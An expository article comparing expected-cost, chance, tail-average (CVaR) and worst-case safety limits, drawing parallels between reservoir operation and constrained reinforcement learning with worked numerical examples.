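# Expected, probabilistic and worst-case safety limits: reservoir operation and constrained reinforcement learning

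## Reservoirs and learning agents as one kind of control problem

A safety limit restricts how much harm a decision rule may cause while it pursues some other goal. A dam operator, for example, must supply water to farms and turbines without flooding the city downstream. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, needs such limits wherever the program can do damage. In both cases the outcome depends partly on chance, so a limit must apply to a particular measure of the uncertain harm. It can cap the average harm, the probability of a failure, the average over the worst few cases, or the largest possible harm, and a decision rule that meets one of these limits can violate another.

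Reservoir engineers have chosen among expected, probabilistic and worst-case limits since the 1960s. Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning, who train programs to earn reward while keeping harm under a threshold, now face the same choice. Results from one field can apply to the other because controlling a reservoir and controlling a learning agent (a program that observes, acts and observes again) are the same mathematical problem, though some differences affect how far the results apply.

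### The reservoir

A dam across a river creates a reservoir, and the point of having one is to even out the flow. Jain, in *Introduction to Reservoir Operation*, a primer from India's National Institute of Hydrology, describes the basic cycle: operators hold back surplus water in the wet season and let it out in the dry one. The water behind the dam is the storage, the water arriving is the inflow, and the water that leaves through gates and turbines is the release. A single accounting identity, the mass balance, ties them together. Kergus, Formentin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-based hierarchical control of water reservoir systems*, write it as follows for Hoa Binh, one of the largest reservoirs in Vietnam:

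$$s_{t+1} = s_t + q_{t+1} - r_{t+1}$$

Here $s_t$ is the storage at time $t$, and $q_{t+1}$ and $r_{t+1}$ are the inflow and release over the following interval. The operator knows $s_t$ when deciding. The inflow has the subscript $t+1$ because nobody knows it until the interval ends.

*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025), a collection of realistic test problems for reinforcement learning, simulates Lake Como, in northern Italy, with a surface area of 145.9 square kilometres. If inflow exceeds release by 100 cubic metres per second for a day, the lake gains 8.64 million cubic metres of water and rises by about 6 centimetres.

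The actual release can differ from the one the operator chose, because the dam can pass only so much water with its gates open and may pass some with them shut. In the Lake Como simulator, the minimum and maximum releases are equal once the level passes 1.25 metres on the simulator's scale. From there the lake discharges about 480 cubic metres per second, and more as it rises, whatever the operator decides. Below −0.5 metres, nothing flows out. The operator therefore has no control over the release at either end of the range, where floods and shortages occur, and has to prevent them while the level is still between these limits.

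Different uses of a reservoir call for different water levels. Irrigation and city supply need water in reserve, and hydropower also benefits from a high level because each cubic metre yields more energy the farther it falls. Flood control needs empty space. In India, Jain notes, most of the year's water arrives in the monsoon between June and September, so the reservoir should end that season as full as possible but needs room during it to absorb floods. An operator who keeps that room will start the dry months short of water if the rains stop early, while one who fills the reservoir early may have to release the water from a late storm onto people downstream.

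### The same problem as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of repeated decisions under uncertainty. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the next. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) adds a safety constraint, so that the task is to maximize expected reward using only policies that satisfy the constraint. When the constraint is a cap on expected cumulative cost, the result is the most common form of constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Each of these elements has a counterpart in the operation of a dam.

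| Term | Meaning | At a reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| State | What the decision-maker observes | Storage, season and inflow |
| Action | What the decision-maker chooses | The release for the next day or month |
| Transition | How one state leads to the next | The mass balance, plus the weather that drives inflow |
| Policy | A rule that maps the observed state to an action | The operating rule |
| Reward | The number to maximise | Energy generated or demand met |
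| Cost | The number that measures harm | Flood level above a threshold, or water not delivered |
| Episode | One complete run over the horizon | For example, one year of operation |

Policies in this sense are much older than reinforcement learning. The simplest in Jain's primer is to release the target demand if there is enough water, release all the available water if there is not, and spill the excess when the reservoir is full. It takes no account of next month, and Jain reports that planners use it in studies but operators do not use it day to day. Operators more often follow rule curves, which the US Geological Survey (2013), in *Frameworks for amending reservoir water management*, describes as seasonal water-level targets that attempt to balance flood control, irrigation and environmental needs. A rule curve sets a level but not how fast to return to it, so it is not quite a policy.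 Revelle, Joeres and Kirby (1969), in *The linear decision rule in reservoir management and design*, proposed a rule that does set the release, as storage at the start of the period minus a constant chosen for that period.

Salaorni and colleagues use a learning algorithm to find the policy. On each day of a one-year episode, their program receives the lake's level, a moving average of past demand and the date, then sets how much water to release. Daily records for Lake Como from 1946 to 2010 provide 65 episodes, 52 for training and 13 for testing. Over the test years, a policy trained with Proximal Policy Optimization, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, earned more reward than four simple fixed rules and was much better at avoiding overflows.

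Its reward, though, combines service and harm in one number. Each day the lake passes the overflow threshold, the score drops by an adjustable weight, whether the excess is a centimetre or a metre. For Hoa Binh, Kergus and colleagues instead square the number of centimetres by which the river at Hanoi exceeds 950 and average over days, so one day at 100 centimetres over counts as much as a hundred days at 10. They then combine this with energy production in a weighted sum. Neither study's objective by itself guarantees that harm stays below a chosen level, because the result depends on the weights. A safety limit measures harm separately from the reward and sets a threshold for it directly.

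### Four kinds of limit

$C$ is the total cost of one episode under policy $\pi$. It varies from episode to episode because the inflows or other random inputs vary. The formulas here leave out discounting, which gives later costs less weight. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) also leaves it out of its probability limit, on the grounds that in engineering a future threat often matters as much as a present one.

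An expected-cost limit caps the average over episodes at a threshold $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d$$

Wachi and colleagues count this among the most popular forms, partly because cost then has the same structure as reward, and an algorithm can multiply the cost by a Lagrange multiplier and subtract it from the reward.

A probability limit, which engineers call a chance constraint, first needs a definition of failure. If failure means a cost of at least $c$, the limit allows it in at most a share $\delta$ of episodes:

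$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(C \ge c) \le \delta$$

Here the probabilistic limit applies to the whole episode. Limiting each step separately is usually a weaker requirement. Neither version takes into account how far the cost exceeds $c$.

The tail average, or conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), does take that size into account. It is the mean cost in the worst share $q$ of episodes, and Chow and colleagues require it to stay below a threshold:

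$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q(C) = \min_{\nu}\left\{\nu + \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\max(C-\nu,\,0)\big]\right\} \le d$$

The best value of $\nu$ is the cost at which the worst share begins. The second term adds the mean excess over $\nu$ within that share, so the formula gives the share's average cost.

A worst-case limit drops probability and names a set $U$ of outcomes, the uncertainty set, against every one of which the policy must hold:

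$$\max_{\omega \in U} C(\pi, \omega) \le d$$

For a dam, each $\omega$ could be a sequence of daily inflows. The related almost-sure limit requires $C \le d$ with probability one under a given model.

In reinforcement learning, the set often contains models instead of outcomes. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires a constraint to hold for every set of transition probabilities in $U$, because the real environment often differs from the training environment. *Fuz-RL* (2026) builds such a set from all models within a fixed distance of a best guess. Both methods still average over random outcomes within each model. They protect against wrong probability estimates but can allow a very large loss if it is sufficiently rare under every model in the set.

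### Two policies with the same average

Suppose policy A causes a loss of 1 unit in 10% of episodes, policy B causes a loss of 100 units in 0.1% of episodes, and neither causes any other loss. At a reservoir, A might be a rule that leaves farmers slightly short of water one year in ten, and B a rule that floods a town once in a thousand years.

| Limit | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.1 | 0.1 |
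| Probability of any loss, at most 1% | 10%, fails | 0.1%, passes |
| Tail average over the worst 1% | 1 | 10 |
| Largest loss, at most 10 | 1, passes | 100, fails |

An expected-cost limit cannot separate A and B at any threshold. The probability limit favours B, and the worst-case limit favours A. Over 100,000 hypothetical episodes, the tail average is the mean loss of the worst 1,000. Under A, each of these has a loss of 1, so the mean is 1. Under B, 100 of them have a loss of 100 and the other 900 have no loss, so the mean is 10. A therefore meets any cap between 1 and 10, while B exceeds it.

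The form of a limit alone determines rather little about these verdicts, which also depend on what counts as failure and how much of the tail is averaged. If failure means a loss of at least 10, policy A never fails and B fails in 0.1% of episodes, so both meet the 1% probability limit. If the tail average covers the worst 10% of episodes instead of the worst 1%, it is exactly 1 for both policies. Over the worst 0.1%, it is 1 for A and 100 for B.

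An error in the model can also raise B's expected cost much more than A's. Suppose the true probability of a loss may be up to half a percentage point higher than the estimate for each policy. Then A's expected cost could be as high as 0.105, and B's could be as high as 0.6. If expected cost must be at most 0.2 under every model in that range, A meets the limit and B does not, even though the limit applies only to averages.

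The general reason for going beyond averages in reinforcement learning is that maximising long-term reward does not necessarily avoid rare, large losses (García and Fernández, 2015). But if a loss of 100 is a hundred times as bad as a loss of 1, and whoever bears it can recover, A and B are equally good and the expected cost correctly reflects that. The case for another limit rests on losses that nobody can make good, or on doubt about the probabilities.

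### Where the comparison is weak

The largest difference between a reservoir and a learning agent lies in the transition. Opening a gate changes the level of the lake, but it does not change the rain. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, use this to split the state into a level $l$, which the release $a$ affects, and an inflow $q$, which it does not:

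$$p(l', q' \mid l, q, a) = p(l' \mid l, q, a)\; p(q' \mid q)$$

The operator already knows the first factor, the mass balance, so only the second needs to be learned. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that in a generic MDP, by contrast, the current state and action both affect everything that comes next. A learner may know none of these effects in advance.

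When inflow is modelled separately from reservoir level, the learner has no need to explore. Inflow unfolds in the same way under every policy, so the learner doesn't have to try a dangerous release to find out how the river behaves. One observed inflow is also enough to calculate the next level for every starting level and every release, even untried ones. Maran and colleagues prove a bound on the reward lost during learning that grows with the square root of the number of inflow states alone. The bound for a standard algorithm grows with the square root of inflow states times levels times actions. With 100 levels and 10 possible releases, the leading term of the standard bound is about 32 times larger, ignoring logarithms. In their test on a simulated taxi in random traffic, the algorithm that used the split found the best policy within a few episodes, while the standard one needed thousands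 to get close.

Rain does not respond to how a reservoir is operated, so engineers can check a new policy against a safety limit by replaying old inflows. For example, they can use the inflows at Lake Como from 1946 to 2010 to test a rule that nobody had thought of in 1946. An agent's log is less useful wherever the environment responds to the agent, because it records only what followed the old policy's actions. Maran and colleagues also apply their split to share trading, but they assume that the investor is too small to move the price. A larger trader changes the prices it will later face. People who deal with an agent may also adapt to it, and a hostile person can look for situations in which it fails.

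An agent may also have to learn the physics of its environment, which may change. Ma and colleagues give the example of a robot whose worn equipment causes unforeseen transitions. Learning by acting in such an environment has its own risks, and Wachi and colleagues distinguish algorithms that aim to satisfy the limit only after training from those that aim to satisfy it during training as well.

Reservoirs don't fit this kind of control problem perfectly either. Evaporation depends on the lake's surface area, which depends on past releases. Maran and colleagues can ignore this only where the lake's walls are nearly vertical and evaporation is small compared with the inflow. Kergus and colleagues, who have daily river flows for Hoa Binh from 1959 to 2008, warn that a policy optimised for one period may do worse in another as hydrological conditions change. Treating years as separate episodes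 is also a simplification, because storage carries over from December to January. Finally, several decades of records can easily miss the rarest failures. If policy B's losses occurred independently from year to year, a 65-year record would have about a 94% chance of containing none.

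## Limits on expected cost

Expected-cost limits are appealing in large part because they simplify computation. Loaiciga and Mariño (1986) observed in *Risk Analysis for Reservoir Operation* that planners usually average a reservoir's uncertain performance to make the mathematics tractable, and that the resulting policies ignore the serious effects of unusual events. Designers of learning agents adopted this kind of limit for a similar reason.

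### Why averages are easy to work with

The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the terms depend on each other. A wet January makes flooding in February more likely, but the year's expected flood cost is still the sum of the monthly expected costs, so a planner can work on one month at a time.

Dynamic programming does this by starting at the end of the horizon and working backwards. For each possible storage level in December, it finds the release with the best result for that month. For each level in November, it finds the release with the best sum of November's result and the expected value of whatever December level follows. If each unit of cost carries a price $\lambda$, the calculation at step $t$ is

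$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big]$$

Here $r$ and $c$ are the reward and cost of the step, and $V_t(s)$ is the best expected total from state $s$ onwards. The calculation uses the present state but not past costs, because these don't affect which release is best from now on.

Linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, can solve the whole problem at once. Its unknowns are the numbers $x(s,a)$, the expected number of times in an episode that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$:

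$$\max_{x \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le d$$

A further equation for each state requires the expected visits to that state to equal the probability of starting there plus the expected arrivals. The policy then takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)$ divided by the total of $x$ over all actions in that state. The safety limit adds one constraint to a problem that computers already solve routinely.

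Some harms cannot be added up month by month. The chance of at least one failure in a year is not the sum of the monthly chances, since one year can contain several failures. Physical damage may not add up either, because a flood cannot destroy the same crop twice. In *Reliability of Reservoir Operation Under Hydrologic Uncertainty*, Lee, Brill and Liebman (1987) compared three ways of counting damage upstream of the dam at Lake Shelbyville, Illinois. The first counted all flooded land each month, the second counted only land that the lake had not covered the month before, and the third counted only land that it had not covered in the previous two months. Counting only new damage requires keeping track of earlier lake levels, which makes the state larger and the computation slower.

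### How the price is found

A planner who knows the right price for harm can ignore the limit and maximise reward minus priced cost. The price is the Lagrange multiplier, and a simple loop can find it:

1. Choose a starting price $\lambda$, usually zero.
2. Find the policy that maximises expected reward minus $\lambda$ times expected cost.
3. Work out that policy's expected cost $\bar{C}$.
4. Raise the price if $\bar{C}$ exceeds the threshold $d$, lower it if $\bar{C}$ is below, and go back to step 2.

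The usual form of step 4, with a step size $\eta$, is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{C} - d)\big)$$

Suppose a dam has three possible operating rules and may average at most two flood days a year. Revenue is in millions of dollars a year, and the price per flood day is in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Revenue | Flood days | Net at price 1 | Net at price 2 | Net at price 3 |
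|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10 | 1 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Middle | 11.5 | 2 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Bold | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 4 |

When the penalty per flood day is zero, the bold rule is best. It causes two more flood days than the limit allows, so with a step size of 0.3 the penalty rises by 0.6. The bold rule is still best at 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8, so the penalty climbs to 2.4, where the cautious rule is best. The cautious rule causes one fewer flood day than the limit allows, so the penalty falls by 0.3 to 2.1 and then to 1.8, where the bold rule is best again. This cycle repeats forever, with one round of the bold rule for every two of the cautious one.

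The average over a full cycle is exactly two flood days and a revenue of 12. The best single rule within the limit is the middle one, which earns 11.5. The loop never selects it because, whatever the penalty on flood days, one of the other two rules does better. To average 12, a planner has to use the bold rule a third of the time and the cautious rule the rest.

The two rules tie at a price of 2, and this multiplier is also the revenue gained by permitting one more flood day. If the limit rose from two flood days to three, the best mixture would earn 14 instead of 12. The latest policy in the loop can exceed the limit even when the average over all the loop's policies meets it. For example, if the loop stops at a price of 1.8, the planner is left with the bold rule, which causes four flood days a year.

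### Failure penalties in reservoir planning

Reservoir engineers adopted this method because policies that maximised expected benefit failed too often. Askew (1974), in *Optimum Reservoir Operating Policies and the Imposition of a Reliability Constraint*, showed that policies found by dynamic programming to have the highest expected net benefit in dollars could still have a significant probability of system failure. Askew added a fixed penalty for each failure, used dynamic programming to find the best policy given that penalty, and used simulation to estimate how often the policy would fail.

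The penalty, like the multiplier, could be adjusted until the failure rate was acceptable, so it did not have to equal the damage from a failure. In a second paper of the same year, *Chance‐constrained dynamic programing and the optimization of water resource systems*, Askew found the best penalty by an iterative search and moved the evaluation of failures into the dynamic program, which needed only small additions. He applied the procedure to four water systems. In *Use of risk premiums in chance‐constrained dynamic programing* (1975), he reported that the search could vary the discount rate instead of the penalty. He compared this to the premium that investors demand from a risky venture, which grows with the probability of failure. Varying the discount rate is less targeted, though, because it changes the weight of every future benefit, while a penalty applies only to failures.

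Askew described these limits as constraints on the probability of failure. In a single month, a probability limit and an expected-cost limit are equivalent if a failure counts as a cost of 1, because the expected cost then equals the probability. Over a longer period they differ. A rule that fails for one month in every ten years and a rule that fails for ten consecutive months once a century have the same expected number of failed months, so with a fixed penalty for each failed month they have the same expected cost. City residents could probably get through the isolated months using other sources, but ten months without supply might force everyone to leave.

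Planners who want a reservoir to operate without failure for its whole life therefore need a different calculation. In *Reliability‐constrained reservoir control problems*, Sniedovich (1979) developed a dynamic programming procedure for constraints defined over that whole period. The model could also evaluate heuristic release strategies, the simpler rules that planners might use in practice.

A penalty can also enforce other operating targets, and the resulting loss shows what the target costs. At Lake Shelbyville, the policy that Lee and colleagues calculated kept the lake roughly 2 to 5 feet below its summer target of 599.7 feet. When they added a penalty to force the lake up to the target, expected annual damages rose by 9%. This figure is an average, so it doesn't show whether the extra damage comes a little each year or in one bad flood.

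Hydropower research still combines expected revenue with reliability limits. Antony Ware, a mathematician at the University of Calgary, described one such method in a 2024 talk, "Reliability-constrained hydropower valuation" (*Wycena działalności elektrowni wodnej przy założonym poziomie niezawodności*). The aim is to find the release strategy with the highest expected revenue that meets targets for risks such as water overtopping the dam or too little flow downstream.

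An earlier set of slides by Ware (2019), *Hydropower Revenue*, explains a version without a penalty. At each moment, the operator estimates the probability of a violation if they switched to the safest possible strategy from then on. While that probability is acceptable, the operator maximises revenue. Once it is too high, they follow the safest strategy until reliability recovers. This rule restricts the operator when the lake is dangerously high. A limit on expected cost calculated at the start of the year can still allow large risks then, because safe conditions in most years offset them in the average.

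### Choosing a release rule by lot

The three rules at the imaginary dam showed why the best policy under an expected-cost limit may be random. *Dynamic Programming and Probabilistic Constraints*, a technical note published in *Operations Research* in 1974, described the general problem. Lagrange multipliers readily produce optimal policies, but there may be gaps between the constraint levels that those policies reach. In the dam example, this method yields only policies with one or four flood days. The note proved that mixed policies, which choose among ordinary policies at random, fill the gaps. In some general circumstances, planners can calculate the ordinary policies first and then construct the best mixture from them.

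Linear programming leads to the same conclusion and also shows how little randomness a policy needs. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more non-zero unknowns than constraints. Here the constraints are one balance equation per state and one safety limit. Each state that the policy visits needs at least one action, and therefore at least one non-zero unknown, which leaves at most one spare. The policy can therefore take a fixed action in every state except one, where it chooses between two actions at random.

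Even so, an operator might find it hard to explain to a flooded town that the dam's release had been drawn by lot. Sniedovich and Nielsen (1983), in *Reliability constrained reservoir control problems*, concluded that water planners were unlikely to accept the idea because they usually interpret probabilities as frequencies. A reservoir has only one history, and how often the operator draws affects that history. If the operator in the example draws one rule at the start and keeps it for thirty years, the town will average either one flood day a year or four, not the permitted two. If the operator draws again each year, the thirty-year average will probably be close to two. Both schemes have the same expected cost if storage carried between years makes no difference.

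Sniedovich and Nielsen still saw randomised strategies as a useful benchmark. No ordinary rule that meets the limit can earn more than the best mixture, so the mixture's revenue is an upper bound for heuristics that produce ordinary rules. The middle rule earns 11.5 against a bound of 12, so a planner who adopts it gives up at most about 4% of the possible revenue. If that is close enough, the planner can stop looking for a better rule.

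### Constrained learning agents

The standard reference for this problem in reinforcement learning is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Wachi and colleagues note that subtracting weighted cost from reward is simplest when both have the same discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.99, however, harm at step 500 counts for less than 1% of the same harm at the start.

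The agent usually does not know the transition probabilities, so it cannot run the loop exactly as a reservoir planner would. It tries its current policy for some episodes, averages the cost, slightly improves the policy at the current price and then adjusts the price. Reward-constrained policy optimization (2019) works roughly this way. Constrained policy optimization (2017) instead searches at each update for a small policy change that increases estimated reward while keeping estimated cost within the threshold. Wachi and colleagues list both among the well-known algorithms built on the expected-cost limit. Their table shows no theoretical guarantee of optimality or safety for constrained policy optimization, although other algorithms for the same problem have such guarantees.

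*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) points out that methods that adjust a policy and a penalty weight together typically guarantee only that the limit holds in the long run. The number of violations during training may be unbounded, which matters far more on a physical robot than in a simulator.

Some limits worded as prohibitions constrain only an average. Wachi and colleagues describe a common formulation in which a robot must avoid a set of unsafe states, such as hazardous areas at a disaster site. Formally, the expected discounted number of visits to those states must not exceed a threshold. If the threshold is above zero, the robot may enter them, even many times in one episode if it stays away in enough others. A threshold of zero does prohibit entry, because costs that cannot be negative average zero only if they are zero with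 probability one.

### An agent that may repeat a damaging action

Castellano and colleagues use a small problem to show how much one can miss by looking only at an average. The agent starts in a state with two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward, causes one unit of damage and returns the agent to the same state. Going right ends the episode.

Suppose first that expected damage must be at most $c$. An agent that observes only its state is always in the same position when it chooses, so it has to go left with the same probability $p$ each time. The average number of left moves before it goes right is $p/(1-p)$. Setting this equal to $c$ gives

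$$p = \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With $c = 5$, the agent goes left with probability 5/6. It causes at least $n$ units of damage only if it goes left $n$ times in a row, which has probability $(5/6)^n$. Castellano and colleagues compare this agent with one that has an almost-sure limit of 5 and goes left five times, then right.

| Damage in one episode | Expected limit of 5 | Almost-sure limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
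| Average | 5 | 5 |
| None | 16.7% of episodes | Never |
| More than 5 | 33.5% | Never |
| 20 or more | 2.6% | Never |
| 50 or more | 0.01% | Never |

The histograms show that damage varies widely from episode to episode under the expected limit, while every episode has exactly 5 units under the almost-sure limit. Both policies earn an average reward of 5, so in this problem the almost-sure limit provides extra safety without lowering the average reward.

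The expected limit allows this wide spread but does not require it. Going left exactly five times in every episode gives the same expected reward and expected cost. So does going left 20 times in a quarter of episodes and not at all in the rest, or 5,000 times in one episode in a thousand. A solver returns the memoryless policy because it does not need to search for one that keeps count. As Castellano and colleagues recall from Altman's book, policies that depend only on the current state can achieve any expected reward available under an expected-cost limit.

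The almost-sure limit makes counting necessary. Castellano and colleagues prove that a policy based only on the original state is not enough in general. In their example, the only such policy that never exceeds the limit is to go right immediately and earn nothing. They give the agent a budget, equal to the permitted damage minus the damage so far, and make it part of the state. For each action they then calculate the smallest budget $k_*$ that can cover every possible consequence:

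$$k_*(s,a) = \max_{s'\ \text{possible}} \Big[\, \mathbf{1}\{\text{damage possible}\} + \min_{a'} k_*(s',a') \Big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals one if moving to $s'$ can cause damage and zero otherwise. The maximum accounts for the worst next state, and the minimum corresponds to the agent acting as safely as possible afterwards. Going right requires a budget of zero and going left requires one, so the agent may go left as long as it has any budget remaining.

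In a second version, each left move still earns a reward but causes damage with a probability of only 0.6. The agent under the expected limit goes left with probability $c/(0.6+c)$, and the agent with the budget keeps going left until it has caused five units of damage. At $c = 5$, both earn an average of 8.3. The standard deviation of their returns is about 8.8 under the expected limit and 2.4 under the almost-sure limit. In the histograms, the agent with the budget earns at least 5 in every episode, while the other agent sometimes leaves immediately and earns nothing.

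A designer could keep the expected limit and lower the threshold. Reducing the chance of 20 or more units of damage to 0.1% would require lowering $c$ from 5 to about 2.4, which would also reduce the average reward. This calculation depends on knowing that the agent makes the same random choice at each step. Without any such knowledge, a limit of 5 on average damage guarantees only that the chance of 20 or more units is at most 25% (5/20).

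The example favours the almost-sure limit in one respect, because the agent causes all the damage itself and can stop whenever it likes. At a reservoir, a large enough inflow may exceed any fixed limit whatever the operator does, in which case no policy satisfies the requirement. The learner must also discover which transitions can cause damage, because an agent that has never seen a rare failure may treat an unsafe action as perfectly safe. It does not need the exact transition probabilities, but the number of samples that Castellano and colleagues prove sufficient grows in inverse proportion to the smallest probability. For a problem with two states and two actions and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 5,800 trials of each action in each state if the rarest transition has a probability of one in a thousand, and 5.8 million if it has a probability of one in a million.

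### When the average is the right quantity

When harms are small, numerous and independent, their expected total is a good predictor of the actual total. Suppose a delivery robot makes 10,000 deliveries and has a 1% chance of scratching a door frame on each. The expected number of scratches is 100, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the total will rarely exceed 130. The owner can budget for repairs and has no particular reason to care which doors are damaged. An almost-sure limit of zero scratches might stop the robot from working at all.

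Averages also take relatively few episodes to estimate in such cases because every episode supplies information. A harm of fixed size that occurs in 10% of episodes takes about 900 independent episodes to estimate with a standard error of 10% of its true value. If the harm occurs in 0.1% of episodes, the same precision takes about 100,000. Policies A and B in the earlier example have the same expected cost, but estimating B's takes over a hundred times as many episodes.

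The robot's owner would be much less comfortable if one fault made it scratch every door on the same day. If that fault had a 1% chance of occurring and the robot made all 10,000 deliveries in one day, the expected number of scratches would still be 100, but the actual number would be either 0 or 10,000. Harm at a reservoir often follows this pattern because a drought affects all the farms in a valley at once.

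A limit on expected cost also assumes that harms are interchangeable at the rate set by the cost function. Lee and colleagues tested this on a hypothetical reservoir operated only for flood control. They calculated damage from the amount by which a release exceeded 30 units, using the square of the excess, the excess itself and its square root. With the square, one release 20 units over the threshold causes damage of 400, while two releases 10 units over cause a total of 200. Causing some flooding now can therefore lower expected damage if it reduces the risk of a larger flood later. With the square root, the single large release causes damage of 4.5 and the two smaller ones cause 6.3, so concentrating the excess in one release does less damage. Lee and colleagues found that neither a convex function like the square nor a concave one like the square root on its own always prevented excessive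 releases while the reservoir still had unused room.

Flood planners' decisions suggest that they weigh rare and frequent damage differently. Loaiciga and Mariño, drawing on a 1958 critique by the economist Otto Eckstein, noted that planners usually justify flood-control projects by the reduction in expected annual damage. Rare floods contribute relatively little to that figure. A flood that causes $2 million of damage every other year adds $1 million to expected annual damage, while one that causes $30 million once a century adds $300,000. A reservoir sized to minimise long-term average damage would therefore protect mainly against frequent floods. Agencies build larger reservoirs than that, because the political pressure to build them comes after catastrophes. This public alarm is evidence that the average leaves out something people are willing to pay for, though it does not prove that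 the larger size is worth its cost.

Loaiciga and Mariño responded by including the spread of results in the decision. For Shasta reservoir in northern California, they planned daily releases for April 1980 using flow records from 1921 to 1980. Their model minimised the variance of revenue minus flood losses while requiring its expected value to reach a chosen level. Repeating the calculation at different levels gave managers a curve of trade-offs between expected revenue and variance. Variance is only a rough guide to catastrophe because it counts unexpectedly good months as risk as well as bad ones. The model also assumed that combined streamflows follow a normal distribution, under which extreme flows are very rare.

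## Limits on the probability of failure in reservoir planning and operation

A planner who doesn't want to rely on average performance can limit how often the reservoir may fail. Askew did this indirectly, by adjusting a penalty until simulated failures were rare enough. Another method makes the permitted probability of failure a constraint in the optimisation. This is hard in general, because the chance that a reservoir will be empty next autumn depends on every release until then, and each release depends on earlier inflows. In 1969 engineers avoided the difficulty by considering only one very simple kind of release rule.

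### Turning a probability into a linear inequality

*Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), by Abraham Charnes and William Cooper, gives a general method for planning over time under uncertainty. The planner first finds the best probability distributions for the uncertain quantities, then approximates them as closely as possible with decision rules of a prescribed form. Because the form is prescribed, the planner has to choose only a few numbers instead of searching over every possible function of the past.

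For reservoirs, Revelle and colleagues prescribed their linear decision rule, storage minus a seasonal constant $b$:

$$r_{t+1} = s_t - b_{t+1}$$

Putting this into the mass balance gives

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + q_{t+1} - (s_t - b_{t+1}) = q_{t+1} + b_{t+1}$$

The old storage cancels. Storage at the end of a season depends only on that season's inflow and a constant that the planner chooses, whatever happened in earlier years. Since $s_t = q_t + b_t$ by the same argument, the release is

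$$r_{t+1} = q_t + b_t - b_{t+1}$$

Suppose the planner wants the release to reach a minimum $r_{\min}$, the storage to stay above a minimum $s_{\min}$, and the storage to fit within the capacity $K$, each with a probability of at least 90%. Let $Q_t(p)$ be the inflow quantile for season $t$, the amount that the inflow falls below with probability $p$. In one season in ten, for example, the inflow is less than $Q_t(0.1)$. The three requirements become

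$$r_{\min} - b_t + b_{t+1} \le Q_t(0.1)$$

$$s_{\min} - b_{t+1} \le Q_{t+1}(0.1)$$

$$K - b_{t+1} \ge Q_{t+1}(0.9)$$

The planner estimates the quantiles from the flow record beforehand, so they enter the problem as known numbers. The unknowns, $K$ and the constants $b$, are only added or subtracted. A linear program can therefore find the smallest reservoir that meets all the limits, together with the rule for operating it.

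Revelle and Kirby (1970), in *Linear Decision Rule in Reservoir Management and Design*, derived the constraints more rigorously, allowing for evaporation and for earlier failures to deliver a promised release. They also showed that a planner can maximise reliability instead of fixing it in advance. Nayak and Arora (1971), in *Optimal Capacities for a Multireservoir System Using the Linear Decision Rule*, applied the same substitution to a system of several reservoirs. All these limits apply to each season separately and do not account for the size of a shortfall.

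### A reservoir with one kind of season

Suppose every season has the same inflow distribution, normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the constant $b$ never changes. The two constants in the release formula then cancel, and each season's release equals the previous season's inflow. The reservoir therefore releases at least 74.4 with 90% probability, because the 10% quantile of inflow is 100 − 1.28 × 20 = 74.4.

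The capacity follows from the other two limits. To keep storage above the minimum, $b$ must be at least $s_{\min} - 74.4$. To avoid an overflow, the capacity must be at least $b$ plus the 90% quantile, 125.6. The capacity must therefore exceed the minimum storage by at least 51.3 units.

| Reliability of each requirement | Guaranteed release | Capacity above minimum storage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74.4 | 51.3 |
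| 95% | 67.1 | 65.8 |
| 99% | 53.5 | 93.1 |
| 99.9% | 38.2 | 123.6 |

Raising the required reliability from 90% to 99% makes the reservoir 82% larger and reduces the release operators can promise by 28%. The last row depends heavily on the assumption that flows are normally distributed, and the extreme quantiles of a normal distribution may be far from those of a real river.

Under the rule, the release varies exactly as much as the inflow, one season later, so the dam does not even out the flow. Constants that differ by season improve on this by moving a fixed amount of water from a wet season to a dry one. They do not reduce the difference between wet and dry years, because any departure from a season's usual inflow passes into the next season's release.

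### Why a simple rule needs a larger dam

Adding the release inequalities over all $T$ seasons of a year makes the constants cancel, because each $b$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

$$T\, r_{\min} \le Q_1(0.1) + Q_2(0.1) + \dots + Q_T(0.1)$$

The guaranteed release therefore cannot exceed the average of the seasonal 10% quantiles. This limit does not depend on the reservoir's capacity, so if a town needs more water, the linear program has no solution, however large the dam.

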